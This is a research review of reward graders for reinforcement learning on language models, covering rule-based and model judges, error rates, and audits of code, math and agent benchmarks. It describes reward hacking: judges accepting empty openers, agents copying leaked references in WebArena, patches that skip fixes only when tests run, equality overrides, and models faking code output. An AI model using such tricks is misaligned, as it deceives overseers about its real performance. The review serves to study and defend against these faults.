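| Dataset | verl | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 (harder problems) | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 35% | 58% | 47% |

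The paper's headline figures, an average recall of 86% in mathematics and a low of 78%, are both for the verl grader, which mainly compares strings. The other two graders parse answers as mathematics and average 92–93% on the four math datasets. GPT-4o decided which answers were correct, so these figures also depend on a language model's judgment, but its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000.

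Recall also falls as models improve. Math-Verify accepted a smaller share of correct answers from two long-reasoning models than from two weaker ones, because the stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are harder to match with rules.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to check 226,000 answers that a rule-based grader called Prime Verifier had marked wrong. Both models judged 38.5% of the answers correct, and when the team reviewed 200 of these by hand, only one was wrong. The 38.5% is a share of the answers the grader rejected, so it doesn't show what share of all correct answers the grader misses. The most common cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

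### Letting a model review the rejections

Rule-based math graders rarely accept a wrong answer that a model actually wrote, so Huang and colleagues kept the graders' acceptances and sent only the rejected answers to a judge. Their *hybrid* combined Math-Verify with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B once with Math-Verify alone and once with the hybrid. The best version from the hybrid run averaged 57.3 on six math benchmarks, 2.3 points above the 55.0 for the rules, but training took 25.7% longer. Hybrids with a different judge gained 1.9 points when the team trained on Skywork-OR1 and 3.6 points on general science, where the rules had missed the most.

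The judge reviews only answers that the rules rejected, so it can add false positives but not remove them. The small model accepted 49% of the correct answers it reviewed, and 68% of its acceptances were right, so it accepted about one wrong answer for every two correct ones. On Skywork-OR1, almost half of its acceptances were wrong. Overall precision can hide such errors. The hybrid's was still about 98% because the rules had already accepted most of the correct answers.

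The grader in *TinyV* has the same structure, with a small model trained to recognize wrongly rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, it added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take about 6% longer, but its false-positive rate is unreported.

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends the reverse order, with a general language model as a lenient first filter, followed by a model trained specifically for grading. If answers have to pass both, the second model can reject those the first wrongly accepted.

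For answers that are lists, *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) applies the hybrid idea to each item. Rules match what they can, and a judge then checks the rest. The code pairs each predicted item with at most one reference item, so a model that writes "UK", "Britain" and "United Kingdom" gets credit for one country.

### An accepted set that nobody wrote down

Developers can see from a normalizer's code that it will treat 5 dollars and 5 cents as equal, but a language model judge has no such code to read. They can find out which answers it accepts only by submitting them. A new model version or a reworded prompt may change which answers pass without any visible change to the grader. If the judge samples its replies, the same answer can pass on one run and fail on the next. Huang and colleagues used sampling with their reasoning judges to prevent repetition.

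Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, compared both types of grader on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi give the results:

| Grader | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |

Here the language model accepted fewer correct outputs than the rules did, and more wrong ones. If 600 of 1,000 outputs were correct, the rules would accept 538, all of them correct. The language model would accept about 503 correct outputs and 134 wrong ones, a precision of 79%.

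Other judges have different error rates. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B judged answers to MATH problems with 99.7% precision and 95.4% recall, though the answers came from a strong model, which raises precision. Gupta and Joshi also cite a model with the opposite fault, AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Developers therefore have to measure the error rates of the judge and prompt they use.

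Cai and colleagues suggest using the language model more cautiously, to recheck some of the rules' rejections and estimate how often the rules are wrong. The training procedure then corrects for that rate. A mistake by the model shifts the estimate slightly but doesn't directly reward a wrong answer.

### Outputs that contain no answer

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run in which the model stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked these correct even though it was given the reference answer.

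The team then submitted ten such outputs to a range of judges on five sets of questions. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and the other six were openers in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive:

| Judge | Average accepted | Highest for one output and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
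| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Claude 4 Sonnet did worst when the answer submitted to MATH problems was a blank space. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is weak evidence of how often current models make the mistake.

Ordinary accuracy checks would not have revealed the problem. On 500 normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did (a kappa of 0.88 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Those answers came from a model that was trying to answer correctly, and such a model rarely gives just a colon as its answer.

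Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false acceptance rate on two mathematics benchmarks, from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. This is possibly because a judge that is given the question starts solving it and then approves its own solution. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions, where the judge often needs the question to interpret the answer.

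The prompt may also explain an apparent conflict between two papers. Huang and colleagues tried to fool Qwen2.5-72B with stray symbols, gibberish and similar answers, and no type of answer in their main results worked more than 1.3% of the time. The prompt they describe for untrained judges omits the question and includes an instruction to reject nonsense.

### Reasoning judges and label-only judges

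Some judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, while others output only a label such as "correct". Reasoning helps with hard comparisons. For example, a small DeepSeek model recognized that 45° equals π/4 by converting the units step by step. But Huang and colleagues found that reasoning judges were generally easier to fool. They tested 13 kinds of fooling answer on 471 problems. The last column here gives the highest success rate among six representative kinds, and the middle columns cover ordinary answers that Math-Verify had rejected:

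| Judge | Precision | Recall | Most successful trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, reasons | 68% | 49% | 25.5% |
| The same model after training to grade, reasons | 73% | 62% | 35.0% |
| general-verifier, trained to grade, reasons | 90% | 86% | 28.5% |
| xVerify-3B, trained to grade, label only | 90% | 78% | 1.1% |

Training the first model to grade improved its precision and recall but made it easier to fool. A training run that used it as the judge eventually collapsed. By precision and recall alone, general-verifier would look like the best choice in the table.

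Huang and colleagues suggest that the wording of a bad answer can influence a judge's reasoning. An answer that begins "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct" may lead the judge to write a justification and then a matching verdict. A judge that outputs only a label writes no justification, and training on labels may also teach it to ignore superficial wording.

The second explanation probably matters at least as much as the first. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-72B accepted two-thirds of the empty outputs when it gave its verdict without reasoning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts reduced that to 50.9%, but the same change raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. So an untrained judge isn't safe just because it outputs only a label.

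Targeted training is more reliable. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled them as incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the mixture accepted the ten empty outputs 0.1% of the time on average, though none of them had appeared in the added data. Its agreement with human graders was as high as GPT-4o's.

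That result covers ten fixed outputs, and an attacker can search for others. Gupta and Joshi describe another team that trained judges to resist the tokens it had found to fool them. A new search still found tokens that the trained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

### Hedged, partial and multiple answers

Judges do well on varied but straightforward answers. On a public test set of numbers, expressions, multiple-choice answers and text, Zhao and colleagues measured 67% accuracy for Math-Verify and 94–96% for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and o1. On a harder version, Math-Verify scored 76% and the three models 84–89%.

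Li and colleagues tested judges on one model's expert-labelled answers to 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. When the judges saw the full response and had room only for a short verdict, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B accepted 93.7% of the correct answers, and xVerify-8B, a model trained to grade, accepted 85.5%. But Qwen2.5-7B had lower overall accuracy, at 83.5% against 90.0%. Since 55% of the answers were wrong, these figures imply that Qwen2.5-7B accepted about a quarter of the wrong ones and xVerify-8B about 6%. xVerify-8B was too strict in mathematics, where it accepted only 55.8% of correct answers.

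Whether a hedged answer passes depends heavily on the judge's instructions. The prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tells the judge to fail an answer that gives several possibilities without choosing one. The prompt in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tells it to pass an answer if "ANY part" agrees with the reference, unless the answer contradicts the reference or matches a listed wrong answer. If the reference is `Paris`, "Paris or Lyon" should fail under the first prompt and may well pass under the second.

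Two people graded 235 responses by the second prompt's criteria and agreed with the judge 90.2% and 86.0% of the time. This shows that the judge mostly followed its instructions, but because the people used the same criteria, it doesn't show that the instructions were strict enough. The lenient wording was meant for long answers that eventually reach the right conclusion, and a strict prompt might wrongly reject some of them.

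Judges can also grade answers with several parts too harshly. *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) compared two memory systems for AI agents. The judge passed one system's answer and failed the other's on 142 questions, and the first author regraded these answers without seeing the verdicts. The author agreed with the judge about 80% of the time and found that it had favored short answers and given too little credit to list-style ones. Agreement was probably higher on the other questions, where both systems' answers got the same verdict.

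The reference often doesn't settle whether a partial answer should count as correct. If the reference is "Lyon" and the model answers "France", the answer is true but less specific. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that comparison with references can miss correct answers that are less specific, or that cover only part of a question with many answers. Averaging several judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes because their errors overlapped so much.

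### Judges built on 2026 models

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses the majority verdict of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. It instructs them to accept differences in capitalization, hyphenation and spacing but never synonyms, so they work much like a careful normalizer. The list of references therefore has to contain every acceptable synonym. During development, many models kept giving valid synonyms that weren't on the list, which is how the team found they were missing.

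Newer models don't lean toward acceptance in every grading role. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write code to grade the work of AI agents, rather than compare two answers directly. Every model's graders were better at rejecting invalid work than at accepting valid work. They accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. On tasks graded by the final state of a system, code from GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none of the deliberate attacks, but it also accepted only 23.0% of valid solutions. Judging a grader therefore requires its recall as well as its false-positive rate.

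### Precision or recall

Researchers disagree about which kind of error developers should work harder to avoid. Those who favor rules argue that accepting a wrong answer is worse because it teaches the model something false, while rejecting a correct one wastes an opportunity. Gupta and Joshi report that false positives do more harm in training than false negatives when the two error rates add up to the same total. A judge's false positives can also be unusually easy to produce, because a judge may accept a response such as "Solution", which a model can write every time, whereas a model needs some luck to find a wrong number that a tolerance accepts.

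Xu and colleagues argue that recall matters in a grader. A model learns from a group of responses only if some pass and some fail, so if the grader rejects the one correct response out of eight, the model learns nothing from that problem. In early training, Prime Verifier found no correct response for 50% of the problems, but the figure fell to 35% when language models rechecked its verdicts. The lost problems tend to be hard ones, where a rare success is most valuable. Developers also often drop problems that rules can't grade, and the team found that models trained only on easily graded questions did poorly on the others.

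The choice between rules and a model judge depends on how many correct answers the rules miss. Math-Verify accepts about 95% of correct answers to MATH problems, so even a perfect judge could add only about 5 points of recall. The benefit in training can be even smaller. Gupta and Joshi note that xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers but improved a trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

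In general science, Math-Verify's recall was 47%. Suppose a judge there wrongly accepted 10% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected 10% of correct ones. Math-Verify would still have better precision, but its two error rates would add up to more than 53%, compared with 20% for the judge. Gupta and Joshi found that some researchers have published advice to put precision first, which here would mean choosing Math-Verify, while others advise minimizing the sum of the error rates, which would mean choosing the judge.

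Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where the rules have both high precision and high recall. Elsewhere, they recommend a hybrid of rules and a judge, preferably a label-only judge. It helps to record which part of a hybrid, or of any other cascade, accepted each answer, as *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* does for its multiple-choice questions.

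## How often these weaknesses appear in code and math graders

No published study counts weak comparisons across a representative sample of graders. The closest studies count wrong answers among those a grader accepted, rewritten answers that passed, flaws in a benchmark's code, or tasks that accept a wrong program. Their percentages have different denominators, so they can't be averaged or ranked.

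### Precision on a model's own answers

The most reassuring figures are the precision rates that Huang and colleagues measured for three rule-based math graders, on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B:

| Dataset | verl | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| ORZ-Math | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 (harder problems) | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
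| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The paper reports precision above 99% in mathematics, which holds for every pair of grader and dataset except Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1. It rounds the figures for verl and Qwen-Math to whole percentages, so "100%" may include a few errors in a thousand. High precision is also easier to reach for a grader that accepts few answers, and verl accepted only about a third of the correct science answers.

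A grader with precision near 99% can still pass more than 1% of wrong answers. On Skywork-OR1, Math-Verify accepted 87.7% of the correct answers. With that acceptance rate and precision, it would have passed 1.6% of the wrong answers if 60% of the model's answers were correct, and 4.3% if 80% were correct.

The labels also limit the precision of these numbers. GPT-4o's labels had an F1 score of 0.98 against labels from two people, so its errors could be as numerous as the false positives it was meant to find. The labeling prompt also gave GPT-4o the extracted answer instead of the full response, so GPT-4o could not have noticed if the grader had extracted an answer that the model later withdrew.

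The general finding is still fairly secure because a different experiment supports it. In the MATH-500 comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based grader accepted no wrong answers.

### Xin's audit

Xin tested four graders on altered reference answers rather than answers written by a model. The audit began with 4,990 reference answers, 2,990 from the GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math datasets and 2,000 synthetic. Xin added the synthetic ones because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the real answers, too few to test. A program then applied 43 transformations, such as adding a full stop or rewriting a fraction, and ran the results through the graders, producing 307,420 verdicts.

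Some of Xin's transformations provably keep or change an answer's meaning. For others, such as adding a unit or a box around the answer, the correct verdict depends on what the grader is meant to accept. Xin reported the results for this second group but didn't count them as errors.

Most of the published results concern the equivalent answers. The graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them, but Xin excluded forms that a grader doesn't claim to handle, so the four percentages rest on different sets of tests. The last column below, calculated from the paper's counts, puts every grader on the same 31,266 rewrites:

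| Grader | Accepted, forms it claims to handle | Accepted, all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math text normalizer | 95.2% | About 87% |
| Reference cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | About 42% |

The normalizer loses its lead in the last column because it rejects every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction. It also loses its lead when Xin leaves out the synthetic references, accepting 87.8% while the cascade accepts 88.3% and the two Math-Verify setups accept 84.1% and 57.5%. The gap between the best and worst graders remains large in both checks. The two Math-Verify setups disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a paper that names only the Math-Verify library leaves out much of what determines its scores.

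The audit also shows why crashes should be counted separately. The cascade reached no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers and accepted all the rest. If crashes counted as rejections, a grader that crashed on every wrong answer in a category would have a false-positive rate of zero there. Xin therefore reports "not available" for any category in which a grader never returned a verdict.

#### What the audit found about false positives

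The paper reports false-positive results only for answers changed to be off by one. Three graders rejected all of these answers, while the cascade accepted them when the reference answer was 10,000 or more. If each grader judged the same 1,287 off-by-one answers, those verdicts make up less than 2% of the 307,420 total. The audit therefore provides much stronger evidence about wrongly rejected answers than about wrongly accepted ones.

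The cascade is a reference design that Xin assembled from common rules, whereas the other three graders come from existing projects. Finding this flaw in one of the four therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the graders in use have it. The flaw does occur in practice, though, since ModelScope's grading module uses the same tolerance.

Some results that Xin didn't count as errors may also come from weak comparisons. The normalizer and the LaTeX setup of Math-Verify both accepted all 2,782 answers with an added unit. Accepting them is sensible if the unit is right, but the audit doesn't report a test with wrong units.

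### Why a precise grader can have a weak comparison

Huang and colleagues' high precision and Xin's flaw can coexist in the same grader. Take the invented counts from the beginning of this report, where a model gets 600 of 1,000 problems right and the grader accepts 540 of those. Suppose the grader also accepts every off-by-one answer when the reference is 10,000 or more. In Xin's test, 16% of the references were that large. If 2% of the model's wrong answers are off by one, the expected number of false positives is

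$$400 \times 0.16 \times 0.02 \approx 1.3$$

Precision would then be about 99.8%, even though the grader accepts off-by-one answers to every problem with a large reference. If no reference were above 9,999, precision would be 100% and the flaw would never appear.

A precision study weights each wrong answer by how often the tested model writes it, so a mistake that the model almost never makes barely affects the result, even if the grader always accepts it. This weighting is right for estimating the error in that model's score, but it can mislead when the model changes. A different model may make the mistake often, and so may the same model after training that rewards it.

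Sample size sets another limit. If a grader accepts none of *n* randomly chosen wrong answers, the true rate for that model could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

A grader that rejects 300 wrong answers without a false positive could still have a false positive rate as high as 1%. Testing more answers from the same model lowers this limit but provides little information about how the grader handles wrong answers designed to pass.

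Xin's audit uses constructed tests and includes no model outputs or training runs, so it does not estimate how much the off-by-one flaw changes a real score.

### Agent benchmarks

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to search for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing its tasks. The agent maps the grading code, looks for eight classes of flaw, and tries to write a working exploit. In May 2026 the team reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and exploits that scored nearly perfectly on nine of them.

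Weak string matching is one of the eight classes. The paper charts the number of flaws in each class but does not give the numbers in the text. It says the flaws are concentrated in four other classes: leaked answers, running code that the agent supplied, gaps in the scoring logic, and trusting results that the agent could have altered. It places weak string matching near the less severe end because such flaws may be exploitable only on certain tasks, or not at all.

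The 219 findings can't be turned into a rate, because each counts once and most affect either a single task or a whole benchmark. The coding agent also recorded them before anyone had shown that they could be exploited.

The string-matching class isn't the same as weak comparison either, because it includes software that searches a test log for the word "PASSED", which a submission can print itself. The team's repairs to the benchmarks show several of the comparison faults described in earlier sections. AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks, had compared some database results as sets, which ignores duplicates, and the repaired version counts them. It had also confused the number zero with a missing value. OSWorld, a benchmark for using desktop software, had given partial credit for text that resembled the reference, and the repaired version requires at least 95% similarity.

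#### WebArena before and after repair

The WebArena exploit passed all 812 tasks. The agent's browser opened a local file containing the reference answer, which the agent then submitted. The paper's overview attributes the result to leaked answers and weak string matching, but its detailed description lists leaked answers, poor isolation and trust in untrusted output. The detailed description fits better, because a copied reference answer would pass even the strictest comparison.

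A later experiment isolates the effect of string matching more clearly. A coding agent repaired the benchmark by blocking access to the files and limiting answers to 4 kilobytes, but it left a form of substring matching in place. BenchJack then submitted the same text for every task, containing every whole number from 0 to 999 and words such as "yes", "no" and "none". This text passed 52 of the 812 tasks, or 6.4%, without using any information about the questions.

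That is the clearest published rate for a single comparison weakness in an agent benchmark. It probably understates how many tasks were exposed, because one fixed text can't list the plausible names or dates for each question. But it measures a deliberate attack, and an ordinary agent has no reason to submit a thousand numbers. After further repairs, BenchJack found no working exploit for WebArena.

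### Code graders and missing tests

Large audits of code graders report much higher rates, but they mostly measure missing test cases. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by writing patches (changes to a project's code) meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the correct one and compared their behavior. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct one.

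The patches show that the equality check was rarely the problem. One patch checked whether either of the two test functions was calling it and skipped the fix only in those cases. Another made a change only for the exact file names used in the test. Such patches return the right values for the tested inputs, so a stricter comparison would accept them too, and rejecting them requires another test.

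The rate also depends on the attacker. With the same tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised it to an average of 57.8% over three runs. A patch can differ from the official one on an obscure input and still be a valid fix, so a stricter count includes only differences on inputs that the bug report describes. By that count, the rates were 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

An earlier version of the paper gave the rate as 28.6%. Rajan lowered it after finding that only the correct fix had passed in three of the 14 tasks counted as vulnerable. Xin still cites 28.5%, as do Gupta and Joshi.

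Other evidence about code graders comes from adding test inputs, which doesn't make loose comparisons stricter, so the false positives they cause can remain uncounted. Gupta and Joshi report that making the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times larger lowered models' pass rates by up to 19.3–28.9%. For MBPP, a similar set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected, but only about half of those programs proved wrong on inspection.

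*Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of exploitable command-line tasks, also counts different faults together, so its headline figures don't separate loose comparisons from other faults, such as graders that the agent can overwrite. While reviewing one benchmark, the team found that an agent could bypass more than 15% of the graders. The final collection has 331 confirmed tasks.

### Corrupting the reference output

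Rajan's audit also contains the closest thing to a direct count of comparison defects. It covers Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark in which agents produce scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. For 40 tasks, Rajan took the reference solution's output and made it wrong in known ways, such as multiplying values by a constant, adding noise, shuffling rows, and replacing numbers with infinity or "not a number". Rajan then ran each of the 780 altered outputs through the task's real grader.

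| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Rejected every clearly wrong output | 35 |
| Accepted outputs scaled or corrupted beyond the stated precision | 4 |
| Accepted a table with its main results missing | 1 |

The task in the last row asked for the locations of the minimum, but the grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table. It therefore gave full marks when the locations were all "not a number".

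Missing test inputs can't explain these results, because the altered outputs were wrong on the case the grader examined. Five of 40 is 12.5%, but with so few tasks the true share for similar graders could plausibly be from about 5% to 26%. The benchmark is also unusual in grading numerical output, where tolerances are hardest to set. One of the five graders accepted a map whose values were all 1.34 times too large, and Rajan didn't repair that grader because an expert would have to decide how much error the scientific method allows.

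Attacks by language models missed all of these flaws. Single attempts at each task exploited none of the five graders, and a more persistent agent scored zero on the four it finished. Rajan attributes this to attackers looking for shortcuts, whereas testing with corrupted outputs reveals loose tolerances and fields the grader never reads. An audit that relies only on attacks may therefore undercount weak comparisons.

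*Veritas* (2026) used a related method on the official graders of several benchmarks. It audited 146 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. On 33 of them, the grader rejected an agent that did nothing, but it accepted a near miss. On another 24, an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison. A near miss could pass because the comparison overlooks a difference or because the missing step never changes the database, and these totals don't distinguish the two causes.

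The same paper shows that the number of weaknesses found depends strongly on the method. When the team removed one block of changes from the correct patch, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks in the coding benchmark DeepSWE still gave the patch full marks. Rajan's attacks on DeepSWE succeeded on only 9 of 112 tasks.

### Graders written by language models

The published audits of graders written by language models find errors in both directions, but none separates weak comparisons from other faults.

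The best precision figure comes from mathematics. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate grader for each theorem to check whether a proposed counterexample was valid. One of the researchers reviewed 177 outputs from trained models. The graders had accepted 101 and rejected 76, and two decisions in each group were wrong.

The paper reports that 2.0% of the graders' acceptances were wrong, which it calls the false-accept rate and which corresponds to a precision of 98.0%. Because the sample is small, the true share could be as high as about 7%. These graders test whether an object meets a theorem's conditions, so the errors don't come from comparison with a stored answer. The team judged the graders by their verdicts rather than their code, because the code contained shortcuts that were incomplete in theory but correct on the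 cases that came up.

Other results are less favorable. The model-written graders in VerifierBench accepted up to about a fifth of invalid work, counting errors from all causes. Rajan had a model write extra tests to block known bad patches, and 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct patch. Rajan then removed those tests and asked a model which of the rest would block a bad patch. The model endorsed 42 tests that could be checked by running them, and 16 of those let the bad patch through. These 16 were too weak, but the cause could be the inputs they tried or what they compared.

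*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) audited 720 tasks in 120 generated web environments for training agents. An automatic check had wrongly passed 12.4% of the tasks in the raw environments as feasible, compared with 2.3% after repair by the paper's own method. Impossible tasks waste training, but these rates don't measure how often graders accept wrong answers.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) checks tests for requirements that the prompt doesn't mention. According to Rajan, it flags over a quarter of the tasks in 168 benchmarks. This kind of audit finds graders that are unfairly strict, but it would miss a grader that accepted every answer, because such a grader adds no requirements to the prompt.

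### What a separate count would need

To count weak comparisons, researchers would have to rule out the other reasons a wrong output can pass. The existing methods suggest a way to do this:

1. Choose graders at random from a defined group, such as all the tasks in one training set, and confirm that each reference answer is right and passes.
2. Change one property of the reference output at a time, such as a sign, a unit, the order of a list or the type of a value. Keep only changes that make the answer wrong for that task.
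3. Run each altered output through the unmodified grader and record which rule accepted it.
4. For wrong programs that pass, repeat the same tests with an exact comparison of plain data. A program that now fails had probably relied on the loose comparison, while one that still passes shows that inputs are missing.
5. Check how often real models produce the outputs that wrongly passed.

A person would have to review some cases from the fourth step, because an exact comparison also rejects harmless rounding differences. The sample should also be larger than Rajan's. If 50 of 400 graders had a flaw, the share would be the same 12.5%, but the plausible range would narrow to about 10–16%.

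The results should include the share of graders with a weak comparison and the share of real outputs that benefit from it. A grader's flaw could be common but rarely triggered, or rare but triggered constantly by one model. For the weaknesses covered so far, the published evidence supplies at most one of these figures:

| Weakness | Where documented | Measured rate | What is unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
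| Substring matching | Wang and colleagues, on WebArena | One fixed answer passed 52 of 812 tasks after an initial repair | How often ordinary agents benefit |
| Clean-up that makes different answers identical | Scoring code from GAIA, NVIDIA and ModelScope | None | How many references have a plausible wrong match |
| Numeric tolerance | Xin, on math graders | 1 of 4 graders accepted off-by-one answers to large-number problems | The share of graders in use with this flaw |
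| Tolerances and unread fields | Rajan, on science graders | 5 of 40 accepted a corrupted output | Rates outside one benchmark |
| Answers that restate the question | Documentation of Verifiers and STACK | None | Whether models learn to do this in training |
| Equality overrides | ImpossibleBench | Over 14% of passes by GPT-5 and o3 on one set of impossible tasks | The rate on tasks that models can solve |
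| Ignoring the order of database rows | BIRD | 13.4% of questions ask for a ranking | How many wrong queries pass as a result |
| Judges that accept empty answers | Zhao and colleagues' tests of older models | 6.0% to 80.6% on average, depending on the judge | Rates for current judges |
| Any weakness in rule-based math graders | Huang and colleagues | 98% to 100% precision | Acceptance of answers built to pass |
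| Any fault in model-written graders | *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* | 2 of 101 acceptances were wrong | The share caused by weak comparison |

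## What reinforcement learning does with a weak comparison

When a model trains on a grader's verdicts, a trick that passes on one task can spread to most of the others. Whether it spreads depends on how often the model produces it at the start of training, how many tasks the trick works on, and how well honest attempts do on those tasks.

### How one accepted output becomes a habit

Suppose the model writes eight programs for a hard task. Seven return wrong values and fail. The eighth returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so it passes. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the eighth program gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38.

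Training then makes the program with the override more likely and the seven honest attempts less likely. The same few lines of code will also pass the next task, whereas an algorithm that solves this task probably won't. As the override spreads through the group, the advantages change:

| Outputs that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
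| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None fail |

If seven of the eight programs use the override and the other is an honest attempt that fails, the honest attempt gets an advantage of −2.65. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Even a correct program in that group would get zero, so training would not favor solving the problem over using the override.

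Training can't reinforce an override until the model writes one. A training run that samples 256 outputs at each of 500 steps draws 128,000 outputs. If the model writes an override once in 100 outputs, one will appear almost immediately. If it writes one once in 100,000, the whole run would produce about one, which might not be enough to reinforce the behavior. In Gupta and Joshi's terms, the override is exploitable in the first case but perhaps not in the second.

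### Why random errors do less damage

Much of the theory of imperfect graders treats their errors as random. Let ρ⁺ be the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate. A wrong output then earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The difference between them is the learning signal:

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With a perfect grader, *J* is 1. Random grading errors multiply the signal by *J*, although dividing by the standard deviation changes the exact size of the advantages. Learning is slower when *J* is between 0 and 1, stops at 0, and goes backward below 0. For the two MATH-500 graders compared earlier, *J* is about 0.90 for the rule-based grader and 0.50 for the language model.

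Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes *J* only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. But the formula does not guarantee that training will succeed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, even though *J* was higher, at 0.4.

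The formula fails for errors that a model can trigger because it assumes that every wrong output has the same chance of passing. If that were true, training would not favor one kind of wrong output over another. But a program with an equality override always passes, while an ordinary wrong program fails. Suppose one wrong program in 1,000 contains an override and the grader makes no other mistakes. The false-positive rate is then 0.1%, *J* is 0.999, and the formula predicts nearly perfect training. If training makes overrides more common, however, the false-positive rate rises, and once 90% of wrong programs contain one, *J* falls to 0.1. An error rate measured before training can't show whether this will happen.

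### Errors planted in an arithmetic grader

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect grader and added one kind of error at a time, so they always knew the model's true accuracy. These are the accuracies of two models after training:

| Wrong answers that the grader accepts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
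|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random half | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Those within 10% of the right answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those in outputs containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those in outputs containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's score by about 3 points, but accepting wrong answers whenever the output contained "python" left it unable to do the task.

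The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned the behavior that came with each word. They used "Certainly" to open reasoning that was mostly correct. With "python", they wrote code they could not run and then made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's *conditional advantage*:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

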